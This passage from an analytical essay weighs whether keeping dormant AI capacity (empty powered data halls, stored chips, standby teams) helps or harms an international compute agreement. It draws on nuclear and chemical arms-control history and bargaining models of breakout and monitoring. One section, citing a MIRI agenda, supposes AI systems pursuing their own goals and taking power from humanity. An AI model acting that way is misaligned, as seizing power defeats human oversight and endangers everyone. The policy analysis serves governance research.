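The safeguards held up very differently over time. Underground testing kept the laboratories in practice for almost 30 years, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Readiness for atmospheric tests depended on a remote base at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, special aircraft, and exercises for tests that never took place. Congress stopped funding the atoll's role in 1993.

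By then underground testing had stopped too. The last American test was in September 1992, and the government has since tried to keep its Nevada site and a core of staff ready to resume testing. In the mid-2000s this cost only about $20 million a year, because other weapons programs paid most of the scientists. But people who had run real tests retired, and their successors could not learn the work fully from experiments without a nuclear explosion.

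The remaining readiness depends on the kind of nuclear test. In 2017 the American nuclear weapons agency estimated that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months to prepare, a fully instrumented one 24 to 36 months, and one for a new weapon capability about five years. A standby AI team might lose readiness in the same way. It could probably still exceed a fixed training limit years after it could no longer build a model as good as its rivals'.

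### Warheads in storage

American and Russian treaties left a lot of dormant capacity unrestricted. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, explain that the agreements of the 1970s mainly capped missiles and other delivery vehicles, while START I, SORT and New START also limited deployed warheads. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It also capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not deployed, but it did not limit warheads in storage.

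Both countries kept large reserves. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 1,930 warheads in storage, more than the roughly 1,770 it had deployed. Many American missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold, so crews could put some of the stored ones back.

START I was meant to make reloading harder. A party that removed more than two warheads from a type of missile had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. New START dropped this rule and counted the warheads on each missile. It also let parties convert launchers so that they no longer counted, which led to another dispute. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that 56 American submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers had lost their nuclear role.

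New START expired on February 5, 2026. Two months earlier, Fella and colleagues described a Russian offer to observe the treaty's limits for another year without inspections. Donald Trump had said it sounded like a good idea, but his government had not formally replied. The treaty's expiry removed the legal bar to loading reserve warheads onto bombers and missiles. Reloading would probably take days or weeks for bombers, months for submarines and years for all the land-based missiles, after which each country might have about twice as many deployed warheads. The two governments had limited deployed warheads but not reserves, so any new arms race would start from those reserves.

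### Chemical plants that could not easily be turned back

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes furthest in dealing with old production sites. It required states to declare their former weapons plants and destroy them. In exceptional cases, states could ask to convert a plant to civilian use, but the converted plant could be no easier to turn back to weapons production than an ordinary civilian plant. They also had to destroy its specialized equipment and admit inspectors for ten years after the conversion.

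Scher and colleagues, who use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for the MIRI draft, count 97 declared weapons plants, of which states destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The convention still lets each party hold a declared stock of up to one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection.

These rules could cover only what states declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile and plants, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

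### Five kinds of rule

Drafters of a compute agreement could borrow five kinds of rule from these treaties. The clauses below are illustrations, and their numbers are guesses.

| Rule | Closest precedent | Possible compute clause | Civilian cost | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the long-lead item | ABM radars | No hall may have more than 50 megawatts connected for over a year without declared chips | High, since builders need power before they have tenants | Yes, from satellites and utility records |
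| Cap and declare it | New START's idle launchers | Parties list all empty halls above 10 megawatts, which may total 5 percent of their working capacity | Moderate, but a slump could push a party over the cap | Mostly, though a bare shell looks like a warehouse |
| Require irreversible conversion | Chemical weapons plants | A closed training site loses its fast links and its large power connection | High for the owner, who loses most of the site's value | Yes, by visiting the site |
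| Require notice of reactivation | Shipbuilding notices in 1922 | Parties give 180 days' notice before putting chips in a dormant hall | Low if construction can continue meanwhile | Yes, if observers know where the hall is |
| Allow it openly | Test ban safeguards | A party may keep a standby team if it publishes the team's size, budget and exercises | Very low | Size and budget, but not everything the team practices |

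A ban on idle power would lengthen breakout time the most. In the earlier example, a party with a powered shell needed 19 months, and without the shell it would need 43. But an honest developer also has to secure power years before its chips arrive. The one-year allowance would help, but a company that lost its tenant could still have to disconnect a hall it had spent billions of dollars on.

A hedger could also say that its new substation was for a smelter, much as the Soviet Union said its radar was for tracking satellites. Drafters could follow the ABM Treaty and regulate something visible, for example by allowing large amounts of spare power only beside declared data centers, where inspectors already work. A party could still divert electricity from a real smelter, but a new reserve would be harder to disguise.

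A cap on empty data center capacity would be easier for parties to accept but would protect less. Under the clause in the table, a party with 20 gigawatts of working data centers could keep 1 gigawatt empty. Once it had filled that reserve with Blackwell chips, the party could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about 45 minutes of training. The cap would mainly limit how far one party could pull ahead of another if the agreement broke down.

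The chemical convention's test for conversion does not transfer well to AI data centers. A converted weapons plant passes if it is no more useful for making weapons than an ordinary chemical plant, which is reassuring because an ordinary plant is a poor place to make nerve agent. But an ordinary AI data center already has most of what a training site needs. A compute agreement would have to demand more, probably that the fast links and heavy electrical equipment be removed and destroyed in front of inspectors. The MIRI draft provides for supervised destruction of unwanted chips and bars anyone from reselling the parts without permission, but it has no equivalent for buildings.

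Notice of reactivation probably offers the best trade-off of the five. The 1922 treaty required a party that built a warship for an outside state to report the dates of the contract and the start of construction. The last stage of building a data center takes about five months, so a company could give notice and continue wiring while it waited. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, which leaves little time to ask questions. A longer period would make filling an empty hall without notice a clear violation from the first delivery, so other parties would not have to argue about what the owner intended. It would not slow down a party that had decided to break out.

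Governments have little alternative to being open about their staff. Engineers can't be scrapped like equipment, and a government that had to disband its team could keep its members available by finding them civilian jobs in the same city. Published budgets and headcounts would at least show whether the team was growing. Other parties could still worry about secret exercises, as they could with any military program.

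Any of these rules could also constrain China more than the United States, or the reverse. Japan came to resent a naval treaty that limited its fleet to three-fifths the size of its rivals', and a lopsided compute rule might not last much longer than that treaty did.

### Dismantling the chips and the factories

The strongest option is to destroy AI chips and the industry that makes them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that stopping production would be simple and that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. If so, getting chips would be by far the slowest part of a breakout. Most of the rules in the table would hardly matter, because a party that already had power, buildings and a team would still need over ten years.

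Scher and colleagues had reasons besides their trust in monitoring not to require a production ban. They wanted a plan that governments might accept, and supervised access to chips gives states a reason to join, since the MIRI draft would presume against selling chips to outsiders. A ban would also still require inspectors to check that factories were making only other kinds of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have struck the wrong balance, and that their more permissive design gets weaker the longer governments wait.

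David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the advocacy group Evitable, argued the opposite in an April 2026 blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He thinks the public debate offers a false choice between letting anyone have dangerous AI and spying on everyone to prevent it. Without the chips, he argues, governments would not need mass surveillance, although they might have to watch people who used to work in the industry. He also fears that governments that wait for a disaster will end up bombing data centers.

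Krueger's plan relies on how few companies make advanced chips. He thinks no single employee could take TSMC's knowledge elsewhere because it is spread across the workforce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Both companies are in countries friendly to the United States. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unrecorded chips, perhaps well above the market price. Countries would check one another's compliance. Krueger expects the United States to be the main obstacle because it is so far ahead.

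He says little about how far the shutdown would go. He writes that consumers would give up little besides AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. A reader asked below the post whether he meant to close all of TSMC, which also makes phone chips. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, a critical interview with Krueger, finds the plan more troubling given what enforcing it would require. Buying out the world's AI servers and networks would cost roughly $800 billion or more at the prices used earlier for a 1-gigawatt site, before any premium or payment for the factories.

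Krueger is right that dismantling capacity would remove a danger that monitoring leaves in place. Rebuilding TSMC would take more than a year, while a country can expel an inspector in a day. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also shows that great powers will sometimes scrap their most advanced equipment if their rivals do the same.

Destroying chips would make any that inspectors miss matter more, and Krueger concedes they would miss some. A party that hid the million or so H100-equivalents that might escape a search would own a small share of the world's computing power under the MIRI draft, but nearly all of it if everyone else had destroyed their chips. Running them all would take about a gigawatt, but 10,000 of them in a 10-megawatt building, near the limit of what satellites can find, could pass the training limit in about three days.

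Dismantling is therefore safest after a thorough search for chips, which would take years of the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft provides for supervised destruction of chips and supervised closure of chip factories, and it leaves room for parties to count what they have first and decide later how much to destroy.

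## Does hedging stabilize agreements or erode them?

Limits on dormant capacity are expensive and hard to negotiate, so they are worth having only if hedging endangers an agreement. Some strategists think hedging instead helps agreements, because states may accept limits more readily if they can keep some capacity in reserve. Nobody has tried either approach with AI, so the closest evidence comes from mathematical models of bargaining and studies of states that could have built nuclear weapons.

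### How hedging could help

A government that joins a compute agreement takes the risk that its rival will cheat or leave. If catching up would then take years, a cautious leader might refuse to sign. A reserve of latent capability makes that risk easier to accept. The US Senate approved the 1963 test ban after the military chiefs had secured promises to keep laboratories and test preparations going, and a few powered shells might similarly persuade a defense ministry to support a compute agreement.

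A reserve also reduces what a rival can gain by cheating, because the other parties could soon catch up. Proposals for virtual nuclear arsenals rely on the same reasoning.

Hedging may also give a party leverage to keep receiving the agreement's benefits. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) describes deals in which one state makes concessions to persuade another not to build nuclear weapons. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of Spaniel's book *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), models these deals as endless rounds of bargaining in which one state could pay to become stronger. If its rival can credibly threaten preventive war, or if weapons cost too much, the state doesn't build them. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons program, and the state accepts.

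A hypothetical example shows why both sides gain. Suppose two states divide 100 units of benefit a year and the potential builder gets 30. Weapons would raise its share to 50 but use up 8 units a year, leaving it with 42. If the rival concedes 12 units, the builder gets the same 42 without building anything. The rival keeps 58 instead of the 50 it would get against an armed opponent.

The deal lasts because the state could still build weapons. If the rival stopped making concessions, the state would start its program, and the saving would disappear. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a summary of a talk by Spaniel, gives one reason such deals can fail. A state that expects to lose the ability to build weapons may build them while it can, even if a deal is available. By this logic, a compute agreement that gradually dismantled a party's data centers could tempt it to break out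 early. A party that kept some capacity could keep demanding chips or access to AI services in return for its restraint.

Leaders have expected latent capability to give them leverage. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of the same name, Fuhrmann (2024) cites a secret 1978 Brazilian document that said nuclear latency increased the country's bargaining power. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of the book, describes a Yugoslav general's public warning in 1977 that an attack would make his country build a bomb. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) reports that Spain gave Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 showing that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann also thinks that letting Iran keep some enrichment helped make the 2015 nuclear deal possible. These cases are good evidence that leaders believed latency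 would help them, but weaker evidence that it did.

### How hedging could do harm

Much of the work of hedging is also the first stage of breaking out. A rival that sees new substations and empty data halls may build its own as a precaution, and the party that built first may then see those as a threat. Fuhrmann quotes a 1981 American intelligence judgment that the emergence of latent nuclear states "could initiate a process of destabilizing counter-actions." Each government might be acting prudently, but all would end up closer to breakout than when they signed the agreement.

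Shorter breakout times leave less time for diplomacy and make a preventive attack more tempting. In an early model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, a state observes a rival's nuclear program but can't see its progress clearly. Without a deal, the observer waits until the rival seems about to succeed and then attacks. Because the observer has to guess, it may start a war over a program that was not close to success.

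Iran's experience is a warning to states that hedge, because its nuclear latency may have delayed attacks but did not prevent them. In April 2025, Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but that American and Israeli suspicion of its intentions invited an attack. Israel attacked two months later. In a war the following year, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, as Inkstick's *In a Nuclear World Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent* recounts.

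A hedge can also create a lobby for using it. The owners of empty halls would earn more if training resumed, and the head of a standby team would benefit professionally from reports that a rival was cheating. The history is mixed. American weapons laboratories continued underground tests for almost 30 years after the 1963 treaty, but Switzerland's nuclear committee eventually asked to be dissolved. AI companies would probably lobby for a restart even if nobody had kept a reserve, so hedging might strengthen this pressure without being its main cause.

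### What hedging does to monitoring

One inequality, adapted from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), can express the arguments on both sides. In the paper's model, one state could secretly arm while another watches it, and the two bargain repeatedly over a set of disputed issues. In each round, the first state can pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempt fails, the observer still detects it with probability *q*. The observer can respond to cheating by ending its concessions, arming itself or attacking. It never receives a false alarm, and both states know all the probabilities.

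If the future counts as much as the present, the agreement deters secret cheating when:

(*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is the largest reward for compliance that the observer could offer and later withdraw. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be if it armed successfully than if the observer caught and punished it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the reward ends if the cheater succeeds or gets caught. The right side is the expected gain, minus the cost of trying.

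A party that hedges raises *p*, because it has less left to build if it cheats. Its rival's hedge lowers *G*, because the rival can soon match whatever the party achieves by cheating. The values in the table are invented, with *S* fixed at 4 and *k* at 0.5 on the assumption that hedging changes neither.

| | Chance of success per round (*p*) | Gain from success (*G*) | Chance of detection needed (*q*) |
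|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 10% | 10 | 3% |
| Cheater partly hedged | 20% | 10 | 22% |
| Cheater fully hedged | 30% | 10 | 46% |
| Both fully hedged | 30% | 6 | 4% |

A one-sided hedge greatly increases the monitoring an agreement needs. In this example, a matching hedge by the rival almost cancels the increase, but only because it reduces the gain from cheating by 40 percent. If it reduced the gain by only 10 percent, the observer would need a 36 percent chance of detecting cheating. The disagreement over hedging is therefore partly about how much a cheater could gain from a short lead, which can't be determined from the model.

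Coe and Vaynman draw the same conclusion about skill in nuclear technology, which lets a state arm faster, so others must watch it more closely. They add that limiting such a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. This is an argument for declared compute reserves, because a hidden cluster would give a smaller advantage over a rival that already had a large reserve.

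A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough for the observer and still safe for the state under inspection. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In that case, better monitoring could make up for any hedge. But real inspectors also learn things that would help in an attack, and an observer that learns too much may prefer to use the information rather than keep the agreement.

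Iraq had no such level in the 1990s. By 1996 it was hedging. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs but kept the people who could rebuild them, and it planned to resume once sanctions ended. Because Iraq could have rearmed quickly, other governments needed very intrusive inspections to feel safe. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive ones because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman think the resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion.

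*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI. Data that prove a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A hedger would especially want to keep these facts from a rival that might sabotage its reserve. Daley proposes monitoring systems that report only on compliance and let the inspected party check that nothing else has leaked. He admits that nobody knows whether such systems would hold up against a determined state.

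Daley also draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to compare missile silos, which are easy to recognize, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places large AI clusters between the two. Empty halls are probably closer to fermenters, because they contain no computing to check and their owner can offer many innocent explanations.

The inequality is too optimistic about hidden hedges. Coe and Vaynman assume no false alarms, but a search for hedgers would produce many, since most data center halls that sit empty during a building boom are not hedges. They also assume that each side knows how quickly the other could arm. If a party conceals its stock of chips, its rivals have to guess *p* and may plan for the worst.

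### Does being closer to breakout bring a better deal?

Spaniel's model is encouraging because the two states reach a deal immediately. In a later theory by Bas and Coe (2018), a hedger has reasons to wait. They conclude that a deal to stop a nuclear program is possible only if the states would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. Such deals are most likely when the program is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and unlikely in between.

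Late deals are possible because a state that breaks one can expect an immediate attack, whereas breaking an early deal might lead to sanctions. Late deals also have to be more generous, since the state gives up more. If a state expects to be offered such a deal later, it will reject an early one and keep building. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past negotiations over nuclear programs and found support for them.

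In a compute agreement, this problem would most likely appear at renewal. If the agreement lasts five years, as Finke suggests, and parties with more advanced hedges got better terms last time, each party has a reason to connect more power and finish more halls before the next talks. Leverage could help preserve the agreement while steadily shortening everyone's breakout time. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by basing each party's benefits on a fixed formula instead of its current readiness, but a party that had moved much closer to breakout could still threaten to leave.

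The comparison is imperfect because Bas and Coe study deals that stop a program, whereas a hedger under a compute agreement has already accepted a deal and is complying with it. The hedger can therefore move closer to breakout while keeping the benefits of membership, which may make the temptation stronger.

### What happened to latent nuclear states

Researchers have also compared states with and without nuclear latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, identified 241 plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing nuclear fuel in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. They combined this list with records of military disputes from 1945 to 2000, treating each pair of states in each year as one case. When other measured factors were equal, a potential target with an operating plant but no nuclear weapons was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute.

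The same study gives some support to the fear that latency makes states more aggressive. Latent states were 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for active weapons programs. They call their findings preliminary and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also counted states with only a laboratory-scale plant as latent, though such a plant is a very weak hedge.

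In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence." They found that latency had no significant effect on whether a state became the target of a violent dispute, and that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted military disputes in general, which can include threats and shows of force. Latency might discourage those without stopping a government that is ready to fight.

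American policy toward latent states has included rewards as well as sanctions. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found in records of diplomatic events that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states with openly declared laboratory-scale plants. This fits the leverage argument, although Washington may have been courting some of these states for other reasons. Researchers also still disagree about whether latent states are more likely to start conflicts. *When personalism matters* (2024) notes that some studies find a link and others find none.

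In later work, Fuhrmann tried to explain the conflicting results by separating latent states according to their aims. He expanded the list to about 250 sites in 33 countries and studied pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010. He measured how well two rivals got along by how similarly they voted at the United Nations. He then compared the change in their voting after one of them gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change in similar pairs where neither had gained one.

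The results depended heavily on whether the new latent state was racing to build a bomb. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years if it was not, and 10 to 32 percent less similar if it was. Fuhrmann also found that restrained states had fewer crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states that were American allies eventually got more US troops. Racing states faced preventive attacks and arms races. If compute hedges worked the same way, rivals' reactions would depend on whether the owner seemed likely to break out, and they would not automatically copy the hedge.

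Fuhrmann classified states by what they were doing, but rivals react to what they think a state is doing. He acknowledges this problem and gives more weight to his case studies than to the statistics. Officials in the same government can disagree about a rival's program, as Israeli officials have about Iran's. A state hedging on compute could mean no harm and still provoke the same reaction as a state that is racing.

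### Why the studies may mislead

States do not acquire nuclear technology at random, and this can distort the results in either direction. A country with dangerous neighbors has more reason to build an enrichment plant and is more likely to get into disputes, which would make latency look more dangerous than it is. Rich countries with powerful allies can afford the technology and are less likely to be attacked with or without it, which would make latency look safer than it is.

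An example with invented figures shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose that some unmeasured advantage cuts a state's yearly risk of a dispute from 10 percent to 5 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of latent states have this advantage but only 10 percent of others do. The average risk would be 6 percent for latent states and 9.5 percent for the rest. Latent states would appear 37 percent safer even if latency itself had no effect.

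Some states also drop out of the comparison. If an attacker destroys a program before its plant opens, the victim may never count as latent. If a latent state decides it needs a bomb and builds one, Fuhrmann and Tkach stop counting it as latent. The states that remain are disproportionately those that avoided attack and found latency sufficient, so a study of them may overstate how well latency works.

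Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison controls for fixed differences between countries, such as geography, but not for other changes that happen at the same time as the restraint. For example, a thaw between two rivals could lead one of them to abandon its weapons plans and also bring their UN votes closer together. Restraint would then appear to have caused an improvement in relations that had already begun.

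Even if these studies were perfect, they would measure what happened to hedgers, not whether agreements lasted. Fuhrmann thinks latency has on balance helped the NPT by giving worried states an alternative to building a bomb. Only 10 of the 31 countries in the earlier dataset went on to acquire nuclear weapons, which is consistent with his view, but nobody knows how many of the other 21 would have built them if they had been unable to hedge.

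### Two states, with and without hedges

An example shows how a hedge affects its owner and the agreement. One state breaks out, and the victim starts its own program as soon as it detects the violation. Each state needs 24 months to complete its program without a hedge and 7 months with one. The victim detects the violation after 6 months if the cheater has no hedge, or after 2 months if it has one, assuming the cheater installs the chips in a hall the victim is already watching.

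Cheater's lead = detection delay + victim's breakout time − cheater's breakout time

Warning time = cheater's breakout time − detection delay

| Who has a hedge | Cheater finishes | Victim finishes | Who finishes first | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 24 | Month 30 | Cheater, by 6 months | 18 months |
| Both | Month 7 | Month 9 | Cheater, by 2 months | 5 months |
| Only the cheater | Month 7 | Month 26 | Cheater, by 19 months | 5 months |
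| Only the victim | Month 24 | Month 13 | Victim, by 11 months | 18 months |

For a state that mainly fears falling behind, hedging is the better choice whatever its rival does. If the rival cheats without having hedged, hedging would turn a 6-month deficit into an 11-month lead. If the rival has hedged and then cheats, hedging would cut the deficit from 19 months to 2. But if both states hedge for this reason, their warning time falls from 18 months to 5. The pressure to match a rival's hedge can arise even without hostility or a misunderstanding.

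A purely defensive hedge is alarming because the other state can see the hall but can't be sure whether its owner means to respond to cheating or to cheat. If only one state has a hedge, that state finishes 11 months ahead when the other cheats and 19 months ahead when it is the one that cheats.

When both states are equally fast, the cheater's lead equals the detection delay. Matched hedges therefore reduce the lead in this example only because the victim detects the cheater sooner. If both states hid their reserves and detection still took 6 months, the cheater would lead by 6 months, as it would without hedges, and the victim would have only 1 month of warning.

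The victim may also hesitate. If its government took 3 months to agree on a response, the cheater's lead with matched hedges would grow from 2 months to 5. The victim would then have only 2 of its 5 months of warning left.

### When the danger is shared

Matched hedges offer some protection against a rival's lead, but not against a danger that threatens everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats loss of control as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In that scenario, AI systems pursuing their own goals would take power from humanity and probably cause its extinction. If that is right, how long the world has to stop the first project matters much more than who finishes first.

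In the example, matched hedges bring the first finished system forward from month 24 to month 7. A hedge held only by the victim also makes things worse, because the victim finishes in month 13, eleven months before the cheater would have. The victim's response would protect it from its rival but bring the shared danger closer.

Hedging could still reduce the danger if it discouraged enough states from cheating. Suppose diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage has a 10 percent chance of stopping a cheater in each month of warning. The total chance of stopping it would be 85 percent with 18 months of warning but 41 percent with 5 months, so a hedged cheater would be almost four times as likely to finish. Matched hedges would therefore have to prevent about three-quarters of attempts just to keep the danger the same.

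The 10 percent figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out the victim's own restart, which would add to the danger. A victim that feared loss of control might not restart, but then its hedge would do little to deter cheating. Hedging therefore works much better when governments see AI as a contest between states than when they see it as a technology that nobody can yet control.

Many governments would probably fear both. Under the same assumptions, they could keep more of the warning time by choosing a slower hedge. Suppose each state has a powered shell but no stored chips or standby team, so that breakout takes 19 months, as in the earlier example. If the other side noticed the chip orders after 4 months, the cheater would have a 4-month lead and the other side would have 15 months of warning. The chance of stopping the cheater would be 79 percent, close to the figure without hedges.

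### Matched, visible and slow

These examples suggest that hedges are least dangerous when the parties can restart at about the same speed, can see each other's reserves, and need a long time to use their own, though each condition has critics.

Matching would be hard to negotiate. Ford doubts that any treaty could equalize the speed at which states rebuild, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Daley points out that a leader who expects a large advantage to become permanent has little reason to accept even monitoring. Matching may also be unnecessary, since Fuhrmann found that rivals often got along better after only one of them gained a latent capability. But those states had convinced others that they were not racing. The United States and China might find that much harder, so hedges of similar size may be a more realistic way to reassure each other.

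The objection to visibility is that it helps an attacker. Mazarr conceded that inspections make a reserve easier to destroy, and Daley worries about what rivals could infer from monitoring data. How much visibility is enough is also a political question. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about acceptable uncertainty. The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests. For compute, it would help to disclose the size of a reserve without its exact location, at least for stored chips. Declaring large data halls reveals less new information because they are already visible from space.

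Slowness is the most disputed condition. Fuhrmann argues that a state gains more influence if it could build a bomb within months. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an aggressor may ignore a distant punishment or expect to prevent it, and that a bomb that takes a year to build doesn't help a country its enemy can conquer in weeks. Tristan Volpe's 2023 book *Leveraging Latency* argues the opposite. In Fuhrmann's summary, a state that gets too close to a bomb loses influence because it can no longer convince others that it will stop short. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) still lists reassurance among the conditions for success, along with high stakes and the ability to make bomb material.

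Volpe's argument fits a compute agreement better. Speed matters for a nuclear hedge because it has to deter an invasion that might be over in weeks, whereas a compute hedge has to answer a rival's training program, which takes time too. If both sides are slowed equally and detection doesn't get slower as well, the cheater's lead is still only the detection delay, and everyone has more time to stop the cheating.

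However, slow hedges are of little use if the parties also run large AI data centers, because a state could seize a working one and skip most of the wait. To keep breakout slow, an agreement would have to restrict chips already in use as well as empty data halls.
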